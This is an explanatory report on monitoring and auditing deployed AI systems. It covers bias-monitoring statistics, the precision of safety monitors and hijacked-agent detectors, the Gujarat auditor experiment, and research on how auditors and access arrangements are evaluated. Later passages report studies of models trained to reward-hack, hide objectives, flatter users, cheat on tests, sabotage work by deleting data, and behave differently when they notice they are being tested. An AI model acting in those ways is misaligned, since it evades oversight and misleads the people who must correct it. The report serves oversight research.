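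Sample size matters more than any refinement of the method. The firm needs about 860 applicants in each group to detect this gap 80% of the time. With only 50 a month in each, the monthly test would detect it about 10% of the time. Dolin and colleagues warn that averages can conceal a failure in a subgroup, but a provider that looks for one among older women at a single warehouse may have no more than 50 applicants a month to compare in each group. The slow harm in the section on incidents, a fall in the shortlisting rate from 20% to 19%, would take about 25,000 applicants per group to detect with 80% probability, or about four years at 500 a month.

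These figures also depend on applicants being independent of one another. If an employment agency sends a hundred near-identical CVs, they give the firm less information than a hundred independent applications would.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A test at the 5% significance level gives a false alarm on a fair system one time in twenty. Over a year of monthly tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the firm compares ten pairs of groups each month, and the comparisons are independent, the probability is already 40% in the first month. More generally, *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) explains that a test designed for a fixed sample will raise a false alarm on a stable model if repeated for long enough.

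The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With twelve tests a year, each uses a significance level of 0.42%, which keeps the yearly probability of a false alarm below 5%. But the chance of detecting the six-point gap in a given month falls from 57% to about 23%.

Pooling several months of data is often better, though it takes longer. The CV-sorter's monitoring plan triggers action when one group's rate falls below 85% of another's over three months. With three full months of data from after the change, this rule would detect the fall to 24% about 84% of the time, and it would give a false alarm on a fair system in fewer than 1 in 100 checks.

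### Adding up small signs with a CUSUM chart

A series of separate tests wastes information, because each starts afresh and ignores a suspicious result from the month before. The *CUSUM chart* (short for "cumulative sum") keeps a running total. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, traces this field of statistics to a 1954 paper on factory inspection by E. S. Page. The formula is:

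S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is the latest measurement, μ is its normal value and k is an allowance for chance variation. The total S_t rises when measurements exceed μ + k and falls when they are below it, but never drops below zero, so a long run of good results cannot offset a new problem. The alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a limit h.

For the CV-sorter, x_t could be the monthly gap between younger and older applicants in percentage points, with μ = 0. A common choice for k is half the change one wants to detect, so a firm looking for a 6-point gap would use k = 3, and it might set h at 6. If the gaps in three successive months are 5.4, 5.0 and 5.2 points, none reaches the 5.5 points that the monthly test requires. But the CUSUM total rises to 2.4, then 4.4, then 6.6, which exceeds h and triggers the alarm in the third month.

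*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) gives the two standard measures for judging such a chart. The *average run length* is the average time the chart runs on a healthy system before a false alarm, and the *expected detection delay* is the average time it takes to detect a real change. By the usual approximations, this chart would take a little under three months on average to detect the six-point gap and would raise a false alarm about once in 30 years. The monthly 5% test detects the gap in 1.8 months on average but raises a false alarm every 20 months. The chart is the better choice for a company that must investigate every alarm. However, it detects only harm to older applicants. Adding a second chart to detect harm to younger ones would double the number of false alarms.

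### Testing by betting

Even a CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) offers a test that an auditor can check after every new case, indefinitely, with a total false-alarm probability of at most 5%.

They imagine a sceptic who bets that the system is unfair. She starts with a wealth of 1. At each step she sees one decision from each group, with 1 for an applicant on the shortlist and 0 for one who is not. Her wealth K then changes as follows:

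K_t = K_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t × (younger applicant's result − older applicant's result))

She must choose her stake λ_t before she sees the pair. If she stakes 0.5, her wealth grows by half when only the younger applicant makes the shortlist, shrinks by half when only the older one does, and stays the same when both or neither do. She declares the system unfair once her wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm probability she will accept, so the threshold is 20 for α = 5%.

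The rule is valid at any time because the bets are fair if the CV-sorter shortlists both groups at the same rate. Wins and losses are then equally likely, so her expected wealth after each bet equals her wealth before it, whatever has happened so far. Suppose she decides to stop as soon as she reaches 20. Her expected wealth still cannot exceed the 1 she started with, and it is at least 20 times the probability that she ever reaches 20, so that probability is at most 1/20. The general result is called *Ville's inequality*. The argument holds however often she looks and whenever she stops, so an authority could examine the record on any day without invalidating the test.

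If 30% of younger applicants and 24% of older ones succeed, only the younger applicant succeeds in 22.8% of pairs, and only the older one in 16.8%. The bettor's best constant stake is then about 0.15, and with that stake she needs about 660 pairs on average to detect the unfairness, or 40 days of applications. In practice she doesn't know the best stake, so Chugg and colleagues use an algorithm that starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it using earlier results, which takes longer. They prove that the expected time grows roughly with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the groups, and no test of this kind can do much better. A gap half as large therefore takes about four times as long to detect.

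The method suits the Act's monitoring arrangements. The chain sends the firm monthly totals without names, which are enough for the firm to reconstruct the list of yes and no decisions and feed them into the test in random order. Auditors can also use data collected for another purpose, provided they know how likely each case was to enter the sample and can weight it accordingly. The test still works if a system is fair at first and becomes unfair later, although it may miss a gap that opens briefly and closes again.

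Chugg and colleagues compared their betting-based test with ordinary ones on credit, census and insurance data. When they repeated an ordinary test on each new batch without correction, in some settings it wrongly flagged a fair model more than half the time. A corrected version kept false alarms down in most settings but was slower than the betting-based test. The researchers used benchmark datasets and trained the models themselves, so the comparison is strong evidence about the mathematics but weaker evidence about how auditors would fare with a company's messy records.

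Permanent protection against false alarms can also make a test slow. Farran built a similar monitor for the accuracy of predicted probabilities and found that it was substantially slower than its rivals when only part of the data had drifted. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* explains one alternative, which is to stake one unit of money at every step on a new game that starts at that moment. Years of normal results before a change then do not reduce the winnings of games that begin after it. On a healthy system, the total winnings cannot on average exceed the money staked, so an alarm set at 10,000 units will take at least 10,000 steps on average to go off falsely. Like a CUSUM chart, this method guarantees that false alarms are rare, but they will eventually happen.

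Equal shortlisting rates are only one definition of fairness. Older applicants might, on average, be more or less suitable for a particular job. *Equality of opportunity* compares shortlisting rates only among people who would have done the job well. The betting method can test that too, but it then needs the true outcomes, which arrive late and are incomplete.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

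Some failures are so rare that a provider may see none. Under the *rule of three*, if n independent cases contain no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because a system with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ probability of producing no failures in n cases, and this probability drops to 5% when p is close to 3/n.

The CV-sorter in the example above handles 12,000 applications a year. A year with no corrupted applications would show only that the corruption rate is probably below 1 in 4,000. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, the firm would need 30,000 uncorrupted applications, which would take two and a half years. The firm must also be sure that it would have noticed a failure. If its staff spot only half of all failures, the upper bound on the rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n, where n is the number of applications.

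A popular chatbot handles 30,000 conversations very quickly. Nobody can read them all, so companies use automated monitors to select which ones a person should see.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 99% of harmful exchanges and 1% of harmless ones. In a million exchanges, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each alarm would need about 500 hours to find the 99 harmful exchanges.

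A rate of 1 in 10,000 is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated in October 2025 that about 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and said such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare. Reading messages one at a time may also miss cases, because signs of risk can be spread over several messages or buried in an ordinary conversation, as OpenAI noted in May 2026.

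The assumed monitor is also better than many real ones. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested safety classifiers at a false-positive rate of 1%. One detected 40.0% of unsafe texts when it answered directly but only 13.8% when it reasoned first, even though reasoning improved its overall accuracy. A provider that chose its monitor by overall accuracy would therefore have picked the version that missed more unsafe texts at this false-positive rate.

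Monitors of AI agents, which act through tools such as email or a web browser, face the same arithmetic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors for agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it would rate a random hijacked run as more suspicious than a random normal one 87.9% of the time. With a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, and with attacks in 2% of runs, it raised 12 false alarms for every true one. With attacks in 0.1% of runs, only 1 alarm in 250 was right. Precision also depended on the harmless runs in the test. At the 2% rate, 11.7% of alarms were right when those runs were plainly benign, and 3.9% when all of them resembled attacks. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little unless the buyer knows the attack rate and the kind of harmless runs used to calculate it.

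*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested whether language models could predict unethical actions. To count as useful, a monitor could miss up to a quarter of those actions, and at least 70% of its alarms had to be right when 8% of cases were unethical. None of the models met both limits, which the paper described as lenient, even though 8% is a far higher rate than most providers would expect.

A second monitor can remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it will flag about 98 harmful and 100 harmless exchanges out of the 10,098 already flagged, so about half of the remaining alarms will be correct. But two monitors' errors are seldom independent. For example, both may well flag a crime novelist's harmless questions about poison.

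How much precision a provider needs depends on what happens after an alarm. Showing a helpline number to 100 people for every one in danger does little harm, but suspending 100 accounts to stop one attacker is much harder to defend.

### Setting the threshold for a live monitor

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, studied a simple monitor that watches a language model's answer as it appears. A second model scores the answer for safety at each step, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score falls below a threshold. They set the threshold with examples that carry safety labels, so that the share of safe answers it flags stays below a chosen limit ε. With n examples, one version of their rule requires:

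(n/(n + 1)) × (share of safe examples flagged) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

The last term is a safety margin for small samples, and it means that monitoring for rare harms takes many labelled examples. The monitor in the earlier example would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 for half its alarms to be right. For that rate, the provider must have at least 9,999 labelled examples, even if the monitor flags none of them.

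The simple monitor did about as well as more complicated ones and raised its alarms earlier, typically about halfway through a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. The quality of the score mattered more than the statistical method. The monitor caught nearly all harmful texts in one dataset when it used a scoring model trained for the task, but fewer than 80% of harmful conversations in a different dataset when it used a general-purpose safety model. The false-alarm guarantee also assumes that the labelled examples resemble the data the system handles in use, so drift can undermine both the monitor and the model.

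### When the language model itself changes

The supplier of the language model inside the CV-sorter can change the model without changing its name. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring such changes by running the old and new versions on the same requests and calculating the share of outcomes that differ. If the firm keeps 1,000 test CVs and the new version makes a different shortlisting decision on 80 of them, the result is 8%. This can reveal changes that don't affect the overall shortlisting rate, such as when the new version adds 40 people to the shortlist and removes 40 others. The measure doesn't show which version is better, so someone still has to look at the 80 CVs.

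A language model's answers also vary from one run to the next. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that in a well-known comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over time, the same version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. If the CV-sorter's model gives different results for 7% of CVs when nothing has changed, a difference of 8% after an update is hardly evidence that the update had an effect. The firm should first run the old version twice to measure its normal variation. None of the studies of changing models that the paper reviews states the smallest change its method could have detected.

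For live traffic, where the same request may never come twice, *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) suggests comparing the distribution of responses in production logs from one period to the next. Xie goes further and treats the whole stream of interactions as a process to monitor with the methods engineers use in factories. The provider scores each interaction, for example by whether the model refused or the user corrected it, and raises an alarm when the scores depart from their normal pattern for long enough. Xie also points out that chatbot interactions depend on each other, because users adapt to earlier answers and those answers feed into later requests. Many textbook guarantees assume independent cases, so a provider that relies on them without adjustment may get more false alarms than it planned for.

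### The choices that statistics leaves open

All of these methods need a threshold that someone has to choose. Dolin and colleagues test whether performance has fallen by more than a threshold τ, which the user sets based on what would matter to patients. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) notes that methods for monitoring a deployed model's risk also require an acceptable level of risk to be set in advance. The betting test can ignore gaps smaller than a tolerance ε, but the larger the tolerance, the longer the test takes to detect gaps just above it. If the true gap is 6 points, the test takes roughly four times as long with a tolerance of 3 points as with no tolerance, and more than 30 times as long with a tolerance of 5 points.

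There is not yet a professional consensus to fill this gap. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on workshops that the US standards institute NIST held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants had no agreed ways to set baselines or to decide which deviations should trigger action, and how often to monitor was an open question.

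Choosing a threshold partly means choosing who suffers from mistakes. After a false alarm, the firm has to investigate and perhaps suspend the product, whereas a missed failure deprives applicants of their chance of a job, probably without their ever knowing. Under Article 72 the firm sets the threshold, so it has a reason to prefer one that seldom triggers an alarm.

A monitoring plan could at least make that preference explicit by stating the smallest gap it is designed to detect, how soon and how reliably it should do so, and how many false alarms the firm expects. A promise to test for bias every month gives almost no information about protection. If the firm instead claims that it will detect a six-point gap within three months, nine times out of ten, an authority can check the claim with a calculator and the number of applicants, and an equality body can dispute it if six points seems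 too many.

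## Experiments on auditors' incentives and access

The calculations in a monitoring plan assume that someone reports the figures honestly and can find the faults worth reporting. Economists tested the first assumption by changing who chose and paid the auditors of Indian factories, and AI researchers tested the second by hiding faults in language models and recording which auditors found them.

### The Gujarat experiment

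Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays an audit firm, which visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Audit teams must renew their certification every two years, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that files false reports can lose its certification.

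*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how little these safeguards achieved. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors were probably not taking measurements at all.

The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment, starting in 2009, with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random to follow new rules, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

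- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, not the plant, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor.
- From the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

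Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-measured a sample of plants under the old rules, without those plants' auditors expecting it. The engineers found about 56% of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported about 84%. The auditors' readings for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, were especially suspicious. They put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose a number there, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

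Under the new rules, the gap between reported and re-measured compliance fell from 29 percentage points to about 5. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported differently depending on which rules applied, so better auditors replacing worse ones cannot explain the drop. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the re-measurements.

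About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new rules. This is a substantial reduction because readings varied widely. For one common measure of water pollution, the standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants that discharged without further treatment, where the limit was 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

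However, the share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Honest reports changed these plants' behaviour because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

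Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started to collude with the auditors over a longer period. The researchers tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

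### How far the result applies to AI

A company that makes cameras for stadiums chooses and pays its notified body, just as a plant in Gujarat chose and paid its auditor, so the conflict of interest is much the same. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) uses evidence from an environmental trial of this kind to argue for independent AI auditors. It also identifies another source of pressure: financial auditors who hope to sell other services to a client tend to produce audits that favour it.

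Re-measurement is harder to transfer to AI audits. The limit for particulates in Gujarat was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar results. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and two competent auditors could disagree about the metric, the test data and the result. If a regulator paid a bonus for accurate audits, auditors might earn it by guessing the checker's answer.

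Some checks on AI are nevertheless easier to repeat than a pollution reading. Smoke changes from day to day, but a provider can save a version of its CV-sorter so that a second auditor can run the same CVs through it a month later. Once everyone has agreed to compare shortlisting rates by age group on a fixed set of CVs, that auditor can check the first one's figures almost exactly. The Gujarat method therefore suits audits of agreed statistics much better than open-ended searches for dangerous behaviour.

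Assigning auditors also has drawbacks. Gujarat had more willing auditors than the experiment needed, and textile plants are much alike, but an auditor may need months to understand an advanced AI model. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better where it takes a lot of work to learn about a client, as in financial auditing. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) predicts that appointment by a public body would reduce conflicts of interest but could cause delays, and that private auditors might get less access than a public authority.

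The auditors in the experiment could have found the truth but often chose not to report it, whereas an auditor of a language model may be honest and still miss a fault.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this with a game. They trained a language model to pursue high scores in training instead of what its developers wanted, a fault known as *reward hacking*, and then trained it not to reveal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three discovered the aim (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

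Four teams are too few to show which tools helped them win, because auditors vary in skill and nobody can play again after learning the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* addressed this problem in 2025 by having AI agents play the same game many times. The agents could talk to the model, search its training data by meaning, and use *interpretability tools*, which translate a model's internal activity into concepts that people can read. The data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning, and an auditor who can only send questions and read answers would not have access to them.

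One published example shows how the extra access helps. The interpretability tools gave the agent a clue that a model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by asking the model relevant questions. Without that clue, an auditor would have had little reason to ask about water.

A single agent won only 13% of its games, partly because it tended to stick with its first theory. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The 42% figure may be too favourable, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents. Another Anthropic agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations, found seven of ten faults that researchers had planted in test models, but it also produced many potentially concerning transcripts that a person had to review.

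Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of cases. They trained 56 versions of an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each attempt it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

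With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. It did best, at 58.0%, with a tool that had the model continue many text openings and collected the results. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse than that tool. On the models easiest to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

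These results suggest that deeper access does not always reveal more. But part of the problem was the investigator, which often failed to use helpful tools or misinterpreted their output. One model had learned to cheat on programming tests, and a tool that read its internals pointed to programming contests. The investigator followed up with general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. A more capable auditor might make better use of the same evidence. The text-continuation tool also requires more access than a public chat window provides, because it bypasses the usual conversation format.

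The scoring allowed ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones, so the results give little indication of how often an auditor would flag a harmless model. The planted behaviours also came from narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops by itself.

Auditors may need the right to alter a copy of the model for some kinds of search. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) retrained a small part of each model on a fixed set of examples. This revealed hidden behaviours even when the auditor did not know what triggered them, and avoided an extensive search through possible questions. So far the method has worked only in controlled settings, and nobody has compared it properly with other approaches.

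### Tests of automated auditors

Anthropic investigates the behaviour of its new models before release. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of this procedure in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and included two without such training. An automated tool called Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts by having one AI model invent situations for another, and additional AI scored the results. A researcher with two hours to study the results classified all five models correctly.

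Petri's overall summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The tool had usually scored the incriminating transcripts correctly, but there were too few of them to change the averages much. For example, if ten transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 for misconduct and the rest score 2, the average is 2.04. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A provider that sends an authority only the average would unintentionally hide the most important finding.

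The experiment was a fairly easy test because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and the auditor was an Anthropic employee who plays a similar role in the company's real audits. An outsider with less experience of Claude might have needed longer.

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) found in *Audit tools of the trade* that Petri's results depend heavily on how an auditor sets it up. They used it to test whether models would cheat on impossible programming tasks, with scores from 1 to 10. When they gave the auditing model a real software project to draw on, the average score in one pairing of auditor and target fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When they instead gave it records of the target's behaviour on a related test, scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving it only a short description of the related test produced most of the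 same rise.

The audited models were the same throughout, so the differences in scores came from differences in the audits. For two other behaviours, following harmful instructions and giving in to a user's bad ideas, neither kind of material had a consistent effect. Each combination had only about 20 runs, but the differences for cheating were too large to explain by chance.

Under any rule that requires a provider to pass an automated audit, a provider that may choose the set-up can, even unintentionally, choose one that produces a low score. A notified body that compares two products should use the same set-up for both, and a report should describe the set-up in enough detail for someone else to repeat the audit.

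### How much access an audit needs

The experiments bear on an older dispute about what auditors should be able to see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access. The examples in the table apply them to the CV-sorter.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it could help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input the auditor chooses | Do two CVs that differ only in age get different scores? |
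| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | How close was the decision? |
| White-box | The full model, including its weights, and the ability to retrain it | Does the model infer an applicant's age when the CV does not state it? |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, documentation and internal test results | Did the training data include enough older applicants? |

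They argue against relying on black-box access mainly because nobody can try every input. Queries can prove that a fault exists, but no finite number of them can rule one out without further assumptions. Auditors also have to guess which inputs matter, and they may never think of a rare trigger. If a product combines a model with a filter, auditors cannot tell from its answers which part prevented a harmful output.

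White-box access gives auditors a different kind of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may tell conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. An auditor with black-box access can only compare the chatbot's answers, while one with white-box access can also check whether the model's internal activity distinguishes between the two groups. If no method finds a difference there, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot treats them alike. It is not proof, because the methods are imperfect, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge.

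*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs. Queries show what the product itself does, work on any type of model, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more. Its position is compatible with arguments for deeper access, because auditors can use documents and internal data to decide where to look and queries to confirm what the product does.

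The right level of access depends on the claim an audit is meant to support. To check whether the CV-sorter shortlists older applicants less often, an auditor mainly needs its decisions and the applicants' ages, and white-box access would add little. Queries alone are weak evidence that a general-purpose model has no hidden aim. In another auditing game that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

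Auditors of the most advanced models have often had less access than this second task requires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) found that outside evaluators mostly sent queries through an interface, often for a few weeks or less, and rarely if ever saw training data or model internals. The paper proposes four levels of assurance to make such limits visible. At the lowest level, an auditor might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That conclusion does not cover abilities that take more skill to bring out, or models the company has not disclosed.

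Deeper audits cost more. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the next. They consider the two highest levels, which would detect most or nearly all deliberate concealment, not yet feasible. At the third level and above, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay, one of the changes the Gujarat experiment tested.

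### When the auditor and customers get different answers

A black-box audit assumes that the auditor is examining the same system that customers use. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) analyses what happens if a company can give the auditor different answers from those it gives customers. An auditor who has only the company's audit interface cannot distinguish a fair system from false answers that meet the fairness threshold, however many questions she asks, so she may certify an unfair product.

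An authority can detect the difference with a second source of data, even an imperfect one. For the CV-sorter, it could use the supermarket chain's logs. It could take 300 past applications, get fresh scores from the provider for the same version of the system, and compare them with the scores in the logs. If all 300 matched, the authority could use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of answers were altered, as long as the provider could not tell which applications would be chosen. The authority would first need to allow for errors in the logs and for the normal variation in a language model's answers.

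A company can also answer honestly during the audit and change its system afterwards. Suppose 1,000 older people apply, and an auditor checks the decisions on 200 of them. The system shortlists 60 of them, or 30%. Even if the company must keep those 200 decisions, it can change the other 800, so the final shortlisting rate for all 1,000 could be anything from 6% to 86%.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) calls the width of this range a *diameter*. Let μ be the quantity under audit, here the shortlisting rate, and S the set of cases the auditor has checked. The diameter is then

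diam(S) = max |μ(h) − μ(h′)|

where h and h′ are any two models that the company could use and that agree with its answers on S. An audit is *manipulation-proof* if the diameter is below a tolerance ε. In the example it is 80 percentage points. To bring it below 5 points, the auditor would have to check more than 950 of the 1,000 applicants.

Knowing what kind of model the company uses can greatly reduce this burden. If the auditor knows that the system shortlists everyone with more than a certain number of years' experience, she can find the cut-off among 1,000 applicants with about ten questions, each halving the possibilities, and so learn every decision. By contrast, a large language model is so flexible that a few answers reveal much less about the rest. This is a mathematical argument for access to documentation, because an auditor who can verify the kind of model has fewer possibilities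 to exclude.

*Fairness Auditing* (2026) proves lower bounds on how much a company can change its system after a fairness audit, and concludes that some manipulation is unavoidable unless the auditor can certify nearly all the cases available to it. It also finds that the cases that best restrict later changes are not necessarily those that measure the current system most accurately, so an auditor with a fixed budget must trade one goal against the other. In the paper's experiments with practical models, the changes were much smaller than the worst case allows.

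An auditor can also compare a company's answers with what she already knows about the cases. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) finds that such knowledge can make a black-box audit harder to manipulate, but public knowledge offers weaker protection because the company has it too. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) studies a similar problem with published scoring rules, which let a company improve its score without reducing the harm. An authority could publish the measure and the threshold but keep the test cases secret. Outsiders could then judge whether the standard was reasonable, and the company could not prepare for specific cases.

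These results show what a dishonest company could do, but they don't measure how often companies do it. They are useful for showing which safeguards would make a difference. If a company gives the auditor special treatment, a larger sample from the company's own interface helps little, while a small independent sample from customers can help a lot. Continued checks after the audit address later changes, which even a perfect one-off audit cannot prevent.

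### Security, trade secrets and privacy

Companies have serious reasons to limit access. A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safety measures and gets a product that may have been very expensive to develop. Auditors may work for several competitors and carry ideas from one to another. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law restricts access to some datasets, and that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

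Some companies have also argued that auditors do not need deeper access. While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. It is more plausible for source code, which reveals little about what a system has learned, than for weights, training data or internal test results.

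Several arrangements would let auditors examine a system without receiving a copy of it. The company can keep the weights on its own servers and run the auditor's analyses there, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. In one version, the auditor develops tests on a mock model and mock data, and the company then runs them on the real ones. This protects trade secrets and personal data, as long as the results do not identify anyone. But detailed enough results could let someone reconstruct parts of the model, so the company and the auditor need a way to settle disputes about particular requests.

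Auditors can also work on the company's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Companies planning a merger let separate "clean teams" read each other's confidential files. Contracts and professional penalties can deter leaks in both settings. Casper and colleagues point out that AI companies already trust employees with the same secrets, although competitors regularly try to recruit those employees.

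Secure hardware could reduce how much auditors and developers need to trust each other. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a computer that keeps data confidential even during processing. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs a test in such an environment and produces a signed record linking the code, the input and the result. An outsider can check the record without seeing the model's weights. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that the same technology could stop developers from gaming evaluations. It also notes that large models run on many chips, so a measurement from one chip might not give an auditor enough information.

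The technology is at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried an arrangement of this kind, using software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. A signed record proves only which model was tested. To confirm that customers get the same model, an auditor needs similar proof from the servers that handle customers' requests, or an independent sample of the answers customers receive.

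These safeguards weaken the case for refusing access altogether, though they do not remove every risk. They are most convincing for audits that run a fixed set of tests. An open-ended investigation, in which each finding determines what the auditor examines next, needs more freedom and is harder to confine.

### Why auditors need data from real use

Recent models detect that they are being tested more often than earlier ones did, and may then behave differently. An audit based only on invented situations can therefore misrepresent how a system behaves in ordinary use, even if the auditor and the company are honest. Auditors need records of what the system did for real users as well as their own tests.

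The sabotage experiment illustrates how much the test setting matters. Treutlein and colleagues trained their three saboteur models on records of real work inside Anthropic. The models misbehaved mainly in that setting and in similar programming tasks, and were hard to tell from harmless ones elsewhere. An auditor who tested them only on general questions would probably have cleared all three.

Ordinary software can fail in the same way without recognising anything. An auditor who tested the CV-sorter in spring 2028 with carefully written, full-length CVs would have missed the problem with the short applications that people at the warehouse were sending by phone. A few hundred of those applications would have been more useful than thousands of invented ones. A work history can identify a person even with the name removed, so the auditor might have to analyse the applications on the supermarket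 chain's own computers and take away only totals. She would then need the chain's cooperation as well as the provider's.

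## Studies of AI systems in use

The best data on AI systems in use come from medicine, partly because hospitals record what happens to their patients, which lets researchers check an AI system's predictions against outcomes. Researchers can rarely do this in hiring.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors recognise it early. In 2018, the US software company Epic Systems released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from electronic records. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

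Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 183 of the cases it found were patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

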